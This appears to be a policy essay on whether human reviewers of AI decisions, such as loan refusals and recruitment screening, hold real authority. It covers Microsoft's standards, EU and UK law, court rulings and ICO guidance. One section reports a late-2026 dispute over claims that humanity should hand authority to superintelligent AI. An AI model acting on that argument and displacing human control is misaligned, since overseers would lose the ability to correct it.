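Version 2 of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022) sets requirements for the teams that build the company's products. Goal A5, "Human oversight and control", applies to all of Microsoft's AI systems. It requires them to include capabilities that support "informed human oversight and control" and sets out what this involves in seven requirements, but it does not make anyone the ultimate arbiter.

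Under A5.1, the team identifies who will be responsible for troubleshooting, managing, operating, overseeing and controlling the system during and after deployment, and documents their responsibilities in an impact assessment. "Loan officers at the customer bank" would probably be enough, because the team has to identify stakeholders, not name individuals.

Under A5.2, the team identifies the screen elements, alerts, reports and teaching materials that will allow overseers to understand the system's intended uses, how to interact with it effectively, how to interpret its behaviour, when and how to override or interrupt it, and how to stay aware of automation bias, which Microsoft mentions by name. ISO/IEC 42001 only suggests telling users about overrides.

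A5.3 requires the team to design these elements into the system "when possible". Where another company controls the interface, Microsoft gives that company guidance instead. This is a large exception because Microsoft's customers often build their own applications. If the bank designs its own interface, the officer's chance of questioning a refusal depends on whether the bank follows the guidance.

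A5.4 is the most demanding requirement. The team must define how it will evaluate, and with what metrics, whether overseers can carry out each oversight function "in realistic conditions of system use". For the credit tool, a good evaluation might hide fifty wrong refusals among a normal week's files and count how many the officers catch at their usual pace. The wording also permits a weak evaluation, such as asking officers to find the override button, though Microsoft recommends that teams have user researchers design the evaluation. The requirement still comes closer to testing real authority than anything in ISO/IEC 42001, and experiments on how often people miss AI errors give good reason for it.

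A5.5 requires the team to set release criteria, and A5.6 requires it to run the evaluation on a near-release version and document the results. If the system falls short, A5.7 requires the team to consult the reviewers named in the impact assessment and write a plan for managing the gap until it can be closed. For uses that Microsoft classes as sensitive, the team must also consult the Office of Responsible AI, the company's central governance team. A5.7 does not require the team to delay the release, so the credit tool could go on sale even with evidence that officers miss most of its errors, as long as the team has a plan. Goal A3, on fitness for purpose, is stricter, because the team's options include discontinuing the system if the evidence does not support an intended use.

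The evaluation in A5 also takes place only before release, and the goal doesn't require the team to repeat it once overseers have grown used to the system. Goal T1, which covers systems that inform decisions by or about people, partly makes up for this. The team must identify who will make the decisions and who will be affected by them, evaluate whether both groups can interpret the system's responses "reasonably well", and set how often to repeat the evaluation. For the bank, that means checking the applicants' understanding as well as the officers'. But only A5 covers whether a tired officer can stop a wrong refusal, which is a different skill from understanding a score.

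### What Microsoft has changed since 2022

Microsoft added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and guidance on more autonomous systems in 2024 and 2025, then rebuilt the whole Standard. The new version has core requirements for every system and others for particular scenarios, such as AI agents, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Lagonsin (2026), in *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report*, dates its publication to the start of September.

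The new Standard has separate chapters for developers and deployers. The Deployer Chapter applies when Microsoft uses another company's AI application, for its own staff or on its websites, so Microsoft is in the same position as the bank. The team assesses the supplier's documentation, evaluates the risks of its own use, and records the remaining risk and its reasons for going ahead. Operators receive guidance on spotting anomalies and intervening. Oversight includes the ability to override or halt the application, and training for the people who supervise it. According to the summary on Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* web page, the chapter helps to keep people "at the center of deployment decisions". Deployment decisions cover whether and how to use a system, so the phrase describes a human in command.

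Neither Microsoft's account of the Deployer Chapter nor the case studies in the report mention an equivalent of A5.4, the evaluation of overseers under realistic conditions. One case study covers Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars on a user's behalf. The developers evaluated whether the agent avoided harmful output, resisted manipulation and kept to its task, but the case study lists no test of whether users notice a bad email before they approve it.

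Approval is nevertheless Cowork's main form of human control. Every action that sends or changes content needs the user's explicit approval, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. A user who asks Cowork to write and send an email to a client has therefore approved the email before it exists. This is convenient, and sensible for something like a lunch invitation, but it means the user decides beforehand instead of acting as a human in the loop, and the product is described the same way in both cases.

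In another case study, under the heading "Human decision authority", Microsoft describes how its human resources advisers review and finalise replies to employees that Copilot helps to draft. The department reported a 20 per cent rise in cases handled, and 72 per cent of advisers used the tool each month. It lists adoption, satisfaction and performance among its measures, but not how often advisers alter a draft, so readers cannot tell whether the time saved came from faster writing or less careful review. The company's software engineers work under a looser arrangement, in which a person may approve the AI's code suggestions, reviewers may look only at high-risk changes, or automated checks may pass doubtful cases to a person.

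Microsoft reviews sensitive uses of AI more closely before release. It calls a use sensitive if it could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or undermine human rights. Lending would very likely meet the first criterion. Microsoft's specialists handled more than 450 such cases between July 2025 and June 2026, and over 30 per cent of them involved agents or similar autonomy. These reviewers have power over whether a product goes ahead and with what safeguards, but they do not review its later decisions about particular applicants.

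Companies are moving towards monitoring AI systems in operation. In *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), which also mentions ISO/IEC 42001 certification for several products, Microsoft argues that organisations must be able to intervene in running systems as well as assess them before deployment. This remedies one weakness of A5, its single test before release. However, monitoring the agent more closely will not show whether the person monitoring it has stopped paying attention.

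### Weaker promises elsewhere

Deutsche Telekom, the German telecommunications company, adopted AI guidelines in 2018 that commit it to being able to deactivate and stop its AI systems at any time. An engineer can test this commitment by trying to switch a system off, but no one can test Bosch's maxim that way. The ability to stop a system does not help a customer it has wrongly turned down, however, unless someone decides that her case justifies shutting the whole system off.

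The carmaker BMW published seven AI principles in 2020. In the one on human oversight, it promises to provide appropriate human monitoring of AI decisions and to consider ways for people to overrule them. The promise requires BMW only to consider an override, so the company could decide against one and still comply.

Fujitsu, the Japanese technology group, emphasised help rather than control in its 2019 AI commitment, which includes striving for human-centric AI and for AI that respects and supports people's decision-making. The commitment assumes that people will keep making decisions but does not specify which ones. A tool that sets out the case for and against each loan would fit it, but it gives a loan officer little basis for objecting if the bank later removes her from the process.

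The table sorts the texts by the powers they reserve for people. Microsoft appears twice because its 2022 Standard and its review of sensitive uses give people different powers.

| Reserved to people | Text | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Every AI-based decision | Bosch, maxim | Emergency braking, where nobody can intervene |
| Decisions that affect people | Bosch, short text | Automatic decisions with a right of appeal |
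| High-impact uses | Microsoft, sensitive-use review | Who decides individual cases after release |
| Power to override or interrupt | Microsoft, Goal A5 | Whether a failed test delays release |
| Power to stop the system | Deutsche Telekom | When someone must use it |
| Monitoring, with overruling as a possibility | BMW | Whether an override exists |
| No particular decision | Fujitsu | Which decisions AI should only support |

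The promise about final authority is the broadest one here and the least reliable guide to what happens in the product. A customer choosing between suppliers would learn more from the results of an A5.4 evaluation.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about handing decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. The argument began with *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, a report by Mills (2026) for the news site Axios. Unnamed sources told her that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had reached a consensus that humanity will hand authority to such systems, and in many cases should. They reason that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. By the same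 logic, if AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical.

Mills connected this view with earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. But he had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions. Amodei's remarks are public, but the evidence for a consensus among staff comes from anonymous accounts, and Mills doesn't say how many employees share the view.

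Rivals stated the opposite position in general terms. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wanted people to have "agency over the future". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a New York Times event that month. Neither man named Anthropic in the statements that Mills quoted. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that it is extraordinarily common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, although not all of them welcome it.

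Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He compared the question with old arguments about autocracy, saying that a ruler's ability to decide faster does not justify giving up self-government. Anthropic told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that his post did not address his previous remarks.

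In his reply, Amodei distinguishes AI governing society, which he opposes outright, from AI completing a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as finding automation "clearly desirable in many cases". He also said that companies may need to restrict how autonomously AI develops the next generation of AI, and to slow or stop some uses so that workers can adapt. 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises him as saying that people may even want to keep doing things that AI does better, so that they continue to understand and control what matters to them. On this account, society, governments, companies and individuals should all help decide how far automation goes, and no single party should settle it alone.

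Amodei then accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with him against the slogans. A year earlier, Suleyman (2025) had promised systems that "keep humans in control". The accusation seems partly fair, since the statements by Wang and Altman reserve the future of society to people but leave open who approves a refund or a refusal, and it applies to Amodei as well. The stated positions hardly differ on who should govern, and none of the three men proposed a rule for sorting decisions that an organisation could put into a policy.

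Such a rule would be most useful for the decisions that his distinction handles worst. Refusing one loan is a task, but if every large bank leaves its refusals to similar software, the people who configure that software largely determine who can buy a home, without a vote in any parliament. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari on a related fear, that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Real authority could then pass to AI systems one task at a time, even if every company kept its promise never to let AI govern.

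## What courts and regulators accept as a human decision

When someone contests a decision in court, the organisation has to show what its human reviewer did, and cannot rely on a job title or a line in a policy. In the European Union, such disputes usually begin with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

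### Article 22 and the token human

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, treats the right in Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) it held that an organisation can infringe the article even if the person affected never invokes it. An organisation may automate a decision covered by the article only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

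A bank therefore has two lawful ways to refuse a loan using AI. It can have a person decide, which keeps the refusal outside Article 22, or it can automate the refusal under an exception and have a person step in afterwards if the applicant asks. The first is attractive because it avoids the extra duties, but it depends on what "solely" means. If the word is read literally, one click by a loan officer would be enough to keep the refusal outside Article 22.

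The EU's data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines they revised in 2018. They wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result does not count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, but their reasoning is persuasive. Article 22 exists to protect people from the particular risks of automated processing, and a click that cannot change the outcome does not reduce those risks. The loan officer with ninety seconds per file has the authority to change the decision and may have the competence, but she does not have time to consider all the relevant data.

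In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, argues that a process is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a system produced it. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the system is deciding by itself and to set up oversight accordingly. The EDPS offers this as practical advice and says it is not interpreting the law. However, the CJEU had already attached legal consequences to heavy reliance.

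### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies lenders with credit scores. Each score is the probability that a person will behave in a certain way, such as repaying a loan. SCHUFA calculates it from the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong.

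SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

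On 7 December 2023 the CJEU answered that it is one if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Article 22 has three conditions, and the CJEU found all of them met:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", so the CJEU read it broadly enough to cover the result of a credit calculation.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics.
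- It must have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases".

The CJEU also reasoned that if the score were mere preparation, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic, because it would have made no decision. The lender would have made the decision but could not explain the score, since lenders generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates it. Nobody would have been both obliged and able to give OQ the explanation OQ was entitled to. The CJEU called this a gap in legal protection and saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies, and the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about whether German law provided one.

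The CJEU did not examine how the lender's staff worked. It applied the word "solely" to the calculation, in which no person took part, so the calculation would still have been solely automated even if an officer had confirmed the refusal afterwards. Her work would matter only if it affected how often the lender departed from the score. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, points out that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about how the banks behave. A lender that could prove it often approves applicants with low scores might therefore get a different answer. The ruling would very probably apply to a lender that refused 980 of 1,000 such applicants, but the outcome for one that refused 600 would be hard to predict because the CJEU set no percentage.

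This test measures how much the score influences the decision, not how carefully the officer reviews the file. Officers who read every file and agreed with an accurate score 98 per cent of the time would look the same as officers who read nothing. That is reasonable for OQ's purposes, since an applicant needs an explanation of a decisive score however carefully somebody read the file. But the ruling gives a bank little help in designing a review. It also fits less well where the bank builds the model itself, because one organisation then holds both the score and the explanation. The gap that concerned the CJEU does not arise there, and the dispute would again be about whether the officer was really involved in the decision.

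### The Uber and Ola drivers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had faced that question eight months earlier, on 4 April 2023, when it decided several cases drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers wanted access to their personal data and an explanation of the automated decisions made about them. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, drivers from the United Kingdom asked in one of the Uber cases how the company matched them with passengers, set fares in advance and calculated their average ratings. In the Ola case, WageIndicator reports, drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and the allocation of journeys.

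The court of appeal found that Article 22 covered several of these processes, including assigning rides, calculating prices and scoring drivers for fraud. No employee decides which driver gets a particular passenger, so the companies could hardly claim human involvement in that decision. It was less clear whether such decisions affect drivers significantly. A driver loses little income from one missed ride, but has good reason to call the effect significant when their income depends on thousands of allocations.

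Uber accused drivers of fraud and closed their accounts. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* recounts that Uber told them the decision was final, with no possibility of reactivation. Uber argued that employees in its risk team had reviewed the cases. The drivers replied that this involvement was not meaningful, and the court agreed, finding it little more than a symbolic act. The employees had worked at a distance, in Kraków, and the drivers had had no chance to give their side.

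Another WageIndicator summary gives the opposite result, reporting meaningful human intervention in every case. That was the first-instance outcome in March 2021, and it does not fit what happened after the appeal. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October 2023 a court found Uber had failed to comply with the April ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. The dispute concerned two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom. The court of appeal had also rejected trade secrets as a reason to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions, the same defence SCHUFA had used against OQ.

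Uber had human reviewers who could presumably have kept an account open, but it lost the case because it could not show that they had used their own judgement. A bank in the same position would need evidence of what its officer looked at, what she could have changed and whether she received the applicant's side of the case, in addition to a log entry with her name and a time.

### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

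Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions in which no person takes a real part. The EU AI Act imposes oversight duties on high-risk systems whether or not a person makes the final decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness, so it covers the bank's model. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

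Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It must build in the necessary measures where this is technically feasible and identify any that the deployer has to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable an overseer to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice anomalies
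- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The EU AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, and it singles out systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers. But the provider has to help overseers remain aware of the bias, which is a weaker duty than reducing it, and a warning in the manual might be enough. In an interview with Andrews for *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter says that too many people treat oversight as a panacea. He notes that professional experience does not necessarily prepare someone to evaluate AI advice. Judges have long training, he says, but there is little research on what would improve their use of AI advice.

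Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, in this case the bank. The bank must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Otherwise, the bank may organise its staff as it chooses.

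Neither article requires a person to approve each refusal. The bank might satisfy both by letting the model refuse applicants automatically while a trained supervisor watches the results and can stop the model. This would still breach Article 22 of the GDPR if no exception applied. The bank therefore can't rely on a provider's statement that its product supports human oversight under the AI Act to show that its refusals count as human decisions.

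Article 14 requires human action before an individual output can be used in one case, remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate verification matters because a second person who sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match may defer to the colleague as readily as to the system. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, which exempts some of the uses in which a false match would do the most harm. The draft European oversight standard also has a section on remote biometric identification systems.

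None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and delayed them. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, employment and education, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The rules for high-risk systems embedded in products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association. Until December 2027, the bank's applicants depend mainly on the GDPR.

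McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has said who the overseer is or how companies should comply. The first omission is deliberate, since a hospital and a bank need different overseers. She also objects that AI systems penalise the person meant to override them, citing chatbots that respond badly to a frustrated user, who can then only start over. Employers may also pressure overseers. The EU AI Act requires overseers to have authority and support, but nothing in Articles 14 and 26 protects an overseer whose manager rates her poorly for delaying cases.

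### Platform work, Britain and California

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps such as Uber's, requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and they are protected from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing so. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

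The directive also covers systems that merely support decisions, which avoids much of the argument over the word "solely" and means a platform cannot escape the rules by adding a reviewer. A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or to do something equally harmful. Workers can get an explanation from a human contact person and ask for a review, to which the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate the effects of individual automated decisions, with workers' representatives taking part. Had these rules applied to the deactivated Uber drivers, a person would have had to make the decision, whereas Article 22 left room to automate it under an exception. But the directive does not define what it means for a person to "take" a decision, so courts may have to consider symbolic reviewers again.

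The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by means of profiling, which resembles the CJEU's focus on reliance. The Act does not say what a reviewer must know or do, but ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement.

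Britain has also reduced the legal consequences of a decision being classed as automated. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records. If a British bank's human review turns out to be token, its decisions may therefore still be lawful if it gave applicants these safeguards. But it may well have omitted them because it believed it didn't need them.

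California's privacy regulator wrote the most exact test of a human decision. Its rules, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as employment, housing and healthcare. A business falls outside them only if a person knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, reviews and analyses the output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

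A recruiter who rejects job applicants after looking at an AI score may understand the score and be free to ignore it, but if she never opens the CVs, she fails the second condition. Her employer must then tell applicants about the technology, answer their requests for information about its use and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. These duties give the employer a reason to claim that she does open the CVs. The rule's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the regulator can check that claim, which is easier if the software records what she opened and for how long.

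### Authority, competence, information and time

These laws differ in their purposes and in what happens when the human decision-maker falls short, but they set similar requirements for that person. The decision-maker must be able to change the result, be competent to assess it and have seen the relevant information. These requirements imply a fourth, enough time, because nobody can analyse a file without time to read it.

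| Test | Authority | Competence | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on GDPR Article 22 | To change the decision | Required | All relevant data | Implied by considering the data |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | To disregard, override, reverse or stop | Competence and training | The system's limits and how to read its output | Implied by "necessary support" |
| Platform Work Directive | To override | Competence and training | No list for overseers; workers receive reasons | Enough staff; two weeks to answer a request for review |
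| UK Act of 2025 | Left open | Left open | Left open; extent of profiling is a factor | Left open |
| California's rules | To make or change the decision | To interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | Implied by the duty to analyse |

Authority is the easiest element to write down, but formal permission isn't always enough. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a recommendation because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. It also describes how Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

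None of the tests sets a figure for review time, but an investigator could calculate how much time officers had. Suppose the bank's model proposes 600 refusals a day and each officer reviews files for seven hours. At ten minutes a file, the bank needs about 14 officers. If it employs two, they have roughly 90 seconds per file, even if its procedures require more. Staff rosters and case counts are ordinary business records, and a bank would find them much harder to explain away than a vague policy.

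A reviewer who has all four elements may still miss errors. The EDPS distinguishes "meaningful" oversight, in which a person can take a substantive part, from "effective" oversight, which prevents harm or improves outcomes. The legal tests mostly concern meaningful oversight, understandably, since a court can establish what an officer had in front of her more easily than how many mistakes she would have caught. Compliance therefore does not prove that applicants are any safer.

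### The supervisors' objection

Some financial supervisors doubt that the individual reviewer is the right safeguard. *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in February 2026 firms told the Bank of England that the approach was failing as generative and agentic systems moved into their core processes. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, also questioned the approach, suggesting that retaining overall accountability matters more.

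Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, made a related argument to central bankers at the end of June. Seers (2026) quotes her as calling it "unlikely to be realistic" to depend on a person for everything an agent does, and reports that she signalled a need for rules designed for such systems. In the speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that the length of software task the latest models could complete doubled about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024, and she thought it might now be growing faster still.

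The supervisors are right about volume. An agent that takes hundreds of small steps to process one application would exhaust any reviewer, and a bank that insisted on approval for each step would create the kind of token human reviewer whom the Amsterdam court disregarded. Accountability also puts pressure on the executive responsible for lending, who can hire staff or replace a bad model, which a loan officer cannot do. Britain's financial regulators already hold named senior managers responsible for particular parts of a firm. In a speech that Burges Salmon (2026) quotes, the chief executive of one of these regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said that accountability for regulated activities "must remain clear", but he also wanted "the right human oversight".

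But accountability is a poor substitute for human review where one decision can seriously harm one person. It usually comes after the harm, and a family that has lost a house purchase gains little from a fine two years later. It also depends on someone discovering the error. Banks seldom discover wrongful refusals, so the responsible executive may see excellent figures while the model rejects sound borrowers. A person who reads the file has at least a chance of noticing the mistake. Financial supervisors may give individual wrongful refusals less weight than a data protection authority would, because they rarely threaten a bank's soundness or the financial system.

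The objection also depends on accountability being more settled than it is. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability, and that the FCA's recent findings on good practice in AI do little to clarify what it expects of firms. If an executive cannot tell what reasonable supervision of an AI agent involves, making her answerable for it gives her only a vague incentive. It may extend to senior managers the responsibility without agency that Gaube and colleagues warned about.

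The FSB's guidance has since moved towards selective human approval. Its June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), said that firms and individuals "retain ultimate accountability" even where machines do most of the monitoring. It also said that effective oversight requires people with enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", which adds incentive to the elements in the legal tests. It proposed rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions, investigating those who approve everything, and requiring one or two people to approve agents' transactions above a certain value. The draft also listed human approval of every decision as one form of oversight that might suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed. Its example was health insurance claims, where nominal review has already led to lawsuits.

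The final version, published in October, went further. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers that make an agent seek human approval. The FSB also dropped its earlier suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason as people do and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The guidance is not binding, but a bank could follow it by having its agent send every proposed mortgage refusal to an officer. The executive would remain accountable for the whole process, including whether that officer has enough time. The GDPR requires the bank to have such an officer anyway, because giving an applicant the name of the executive in charge does not satisfy her right to human intervention.

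## How an organisation puts human authority into practice

A company that promises human decisions still has to settle who will make them, what information that person will see and how much time they will have. In recruitment, employers can easily misjudge whether staff or software is making the decision. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to more than 30 employers about automated tools for screening applicants. Most believed that their staff made the decisions, but the ICO concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions. The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding is weak evidence of how common the mistake is elsewhere.

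The ICO's *Key findings* describe a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places. Suppose its AI policy states that a recruiter decides every application. Applicants first answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have the right to work in Britain, and 1,000 drop out. The other 9,000 write answers to interview questions. An AI tool gives each applicant a score for fit and a colour (red, amber or green), and recruiters invite 400 to an interview.

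*Human review*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, lists the evidence the ICO expects from a company like this. A certification auditor may also check the company against ISO/IEC 42001 and its own AI policy. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems. It covers auditors' technical competence and how audit time is calculated, but none of its headings mentions human review. The toolkit is therefore the better guide to what an auditor might ask about reviewers.

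### Listing and ranking the decisions

The company starts by listing every point at which the tool determines or influences what happens to an applicant. The list should include the eligibility questions, the score, the colour and the order in which applications appear on a recruiter's screen. The order is easy to overlook because it doesn't seem like a decision, but recruiters who fill 400 interview places from the top of a list may never reach the bottom. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent signs that hiring managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' answers.

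The ICO does not treat eligibility questions as decisions, because they apply a fixed rule without evaluating anyone. That is sensible for questions about the right to work but less convincing for those about a required skill, where an applicant may misread the question and drop out without anybody noticing. A careful company would therefore list these questions too.

The specialists who chose what the tool should reward do not count as the human decision-makers. According to the ICO, they did their work long before any real application arrived and could not change a particular outcome. Baum and Laux accept revisable rules as a form of control, but having revisable rules would not fulfil a promise that a person will decide every application.

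The next step is to rank the decisions by how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it. Inviting a weak candidate wastes about an hour, and the interviewer can correct the mistake. If a strong candidate is rejected, that person may have to wait a year to reapply when the scheme recruits annually, and the company will probably never find out. Rejections therefore need more human attention than invitations, but recruiters in a hurry tend to spend their time on the green applications.

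An auditor would ask for the list, the ranking and the reasons for placing a person at some points and not others. The ICO expects regular assessments of where human review is most appropriate, so a list that hasn't been updated since the company bought the tool would be poor evidence. A certification auditor would also compare the list with the Statement of Applicability.

At this stage the company can still change its promise. Like the bank, it can automate rejections if it offers safeguards, including a human review after the decision, which the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls human intervention. If the company wants to call the tool decision support, the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* requires a human to decide whether each candidate goes through to the next stage. Automating rejections openly would be more honest than keeping a promise that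 recruiters have no time to fulfil.

### Who can approve, override and stop

The company now has to name who holds each power. A recruiter can accept or override the tool's suggestion for one applicant. A senior recruiter can reverse that decision, since the ICO expects a way to overturn the work of "one rogue human reviewer". Somebody else should have the power to stop the tool altogether. The head of recruitment may be a bad choice, though an obvious one, because stopping the tool mid-round would ruin the hiring figures on which her performance is judged.

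Under the toolkit, reviewers should be qualified, trained and independent, with enough influence to affect senior managers' decisions, and job descriptions should show the reporting lines. An auditor can learn more by sitting beside a recruiter and asking her to change an application marked red to an invitation than by reading those documents. If her account does not let her, she has no authority in practice to override the tool, even if her job description says she does. The auditor might also ask who can stop the tool when the person authorised to do so is on holiday.

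The next step is to set escalation thresholds. Usually the AI system handles clear cases and sends uncertain ones to a person, so the company might send recruiters only the amber applications, leaving nobody to decide on the red ones. The ICO describes a manager who was trained to review all scores but looked mainly at green candidates and only glanced at red ones before rejecting them. It classes those rejections as solely automated even though he made them himself.

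The ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on 31 March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon (*Automated decision-making*), a person must review each decision while it can still be changed, and occasional spot checks are not enough. The company's policy can therefore use a threshold to decide how much review an application gets, but every application must get some. Recruiters might give each one a standard review and pass it to a senior colleague if the score is within five points of the cut-off or if they disagree with the tool.

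The tool's own confidence should not be the only trigger for human review. The EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own abilities. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on unless its designers built in a way to hand the case to a person. The company should add triggers that do not depend on the tool, such as a foreign qualification or a career break. An auditor would want to see who set each threshold and when it last changed. If the company narrows the band for senior review every time applications pile up, it is setting the threshold by workload rather than risk.

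### What the reviewer sees, and for how long

A recruiter who sees only a colour rating has little basis for disagreeing with it. In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, the recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, along with other material such as CVs. Reasons for the score can also help. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes earlier ICO advice to consider explaining individual outputs and showing a confidence score with each. It also recommends training reviewers to be sceptical and giving them a sense of how often the system is wrong.

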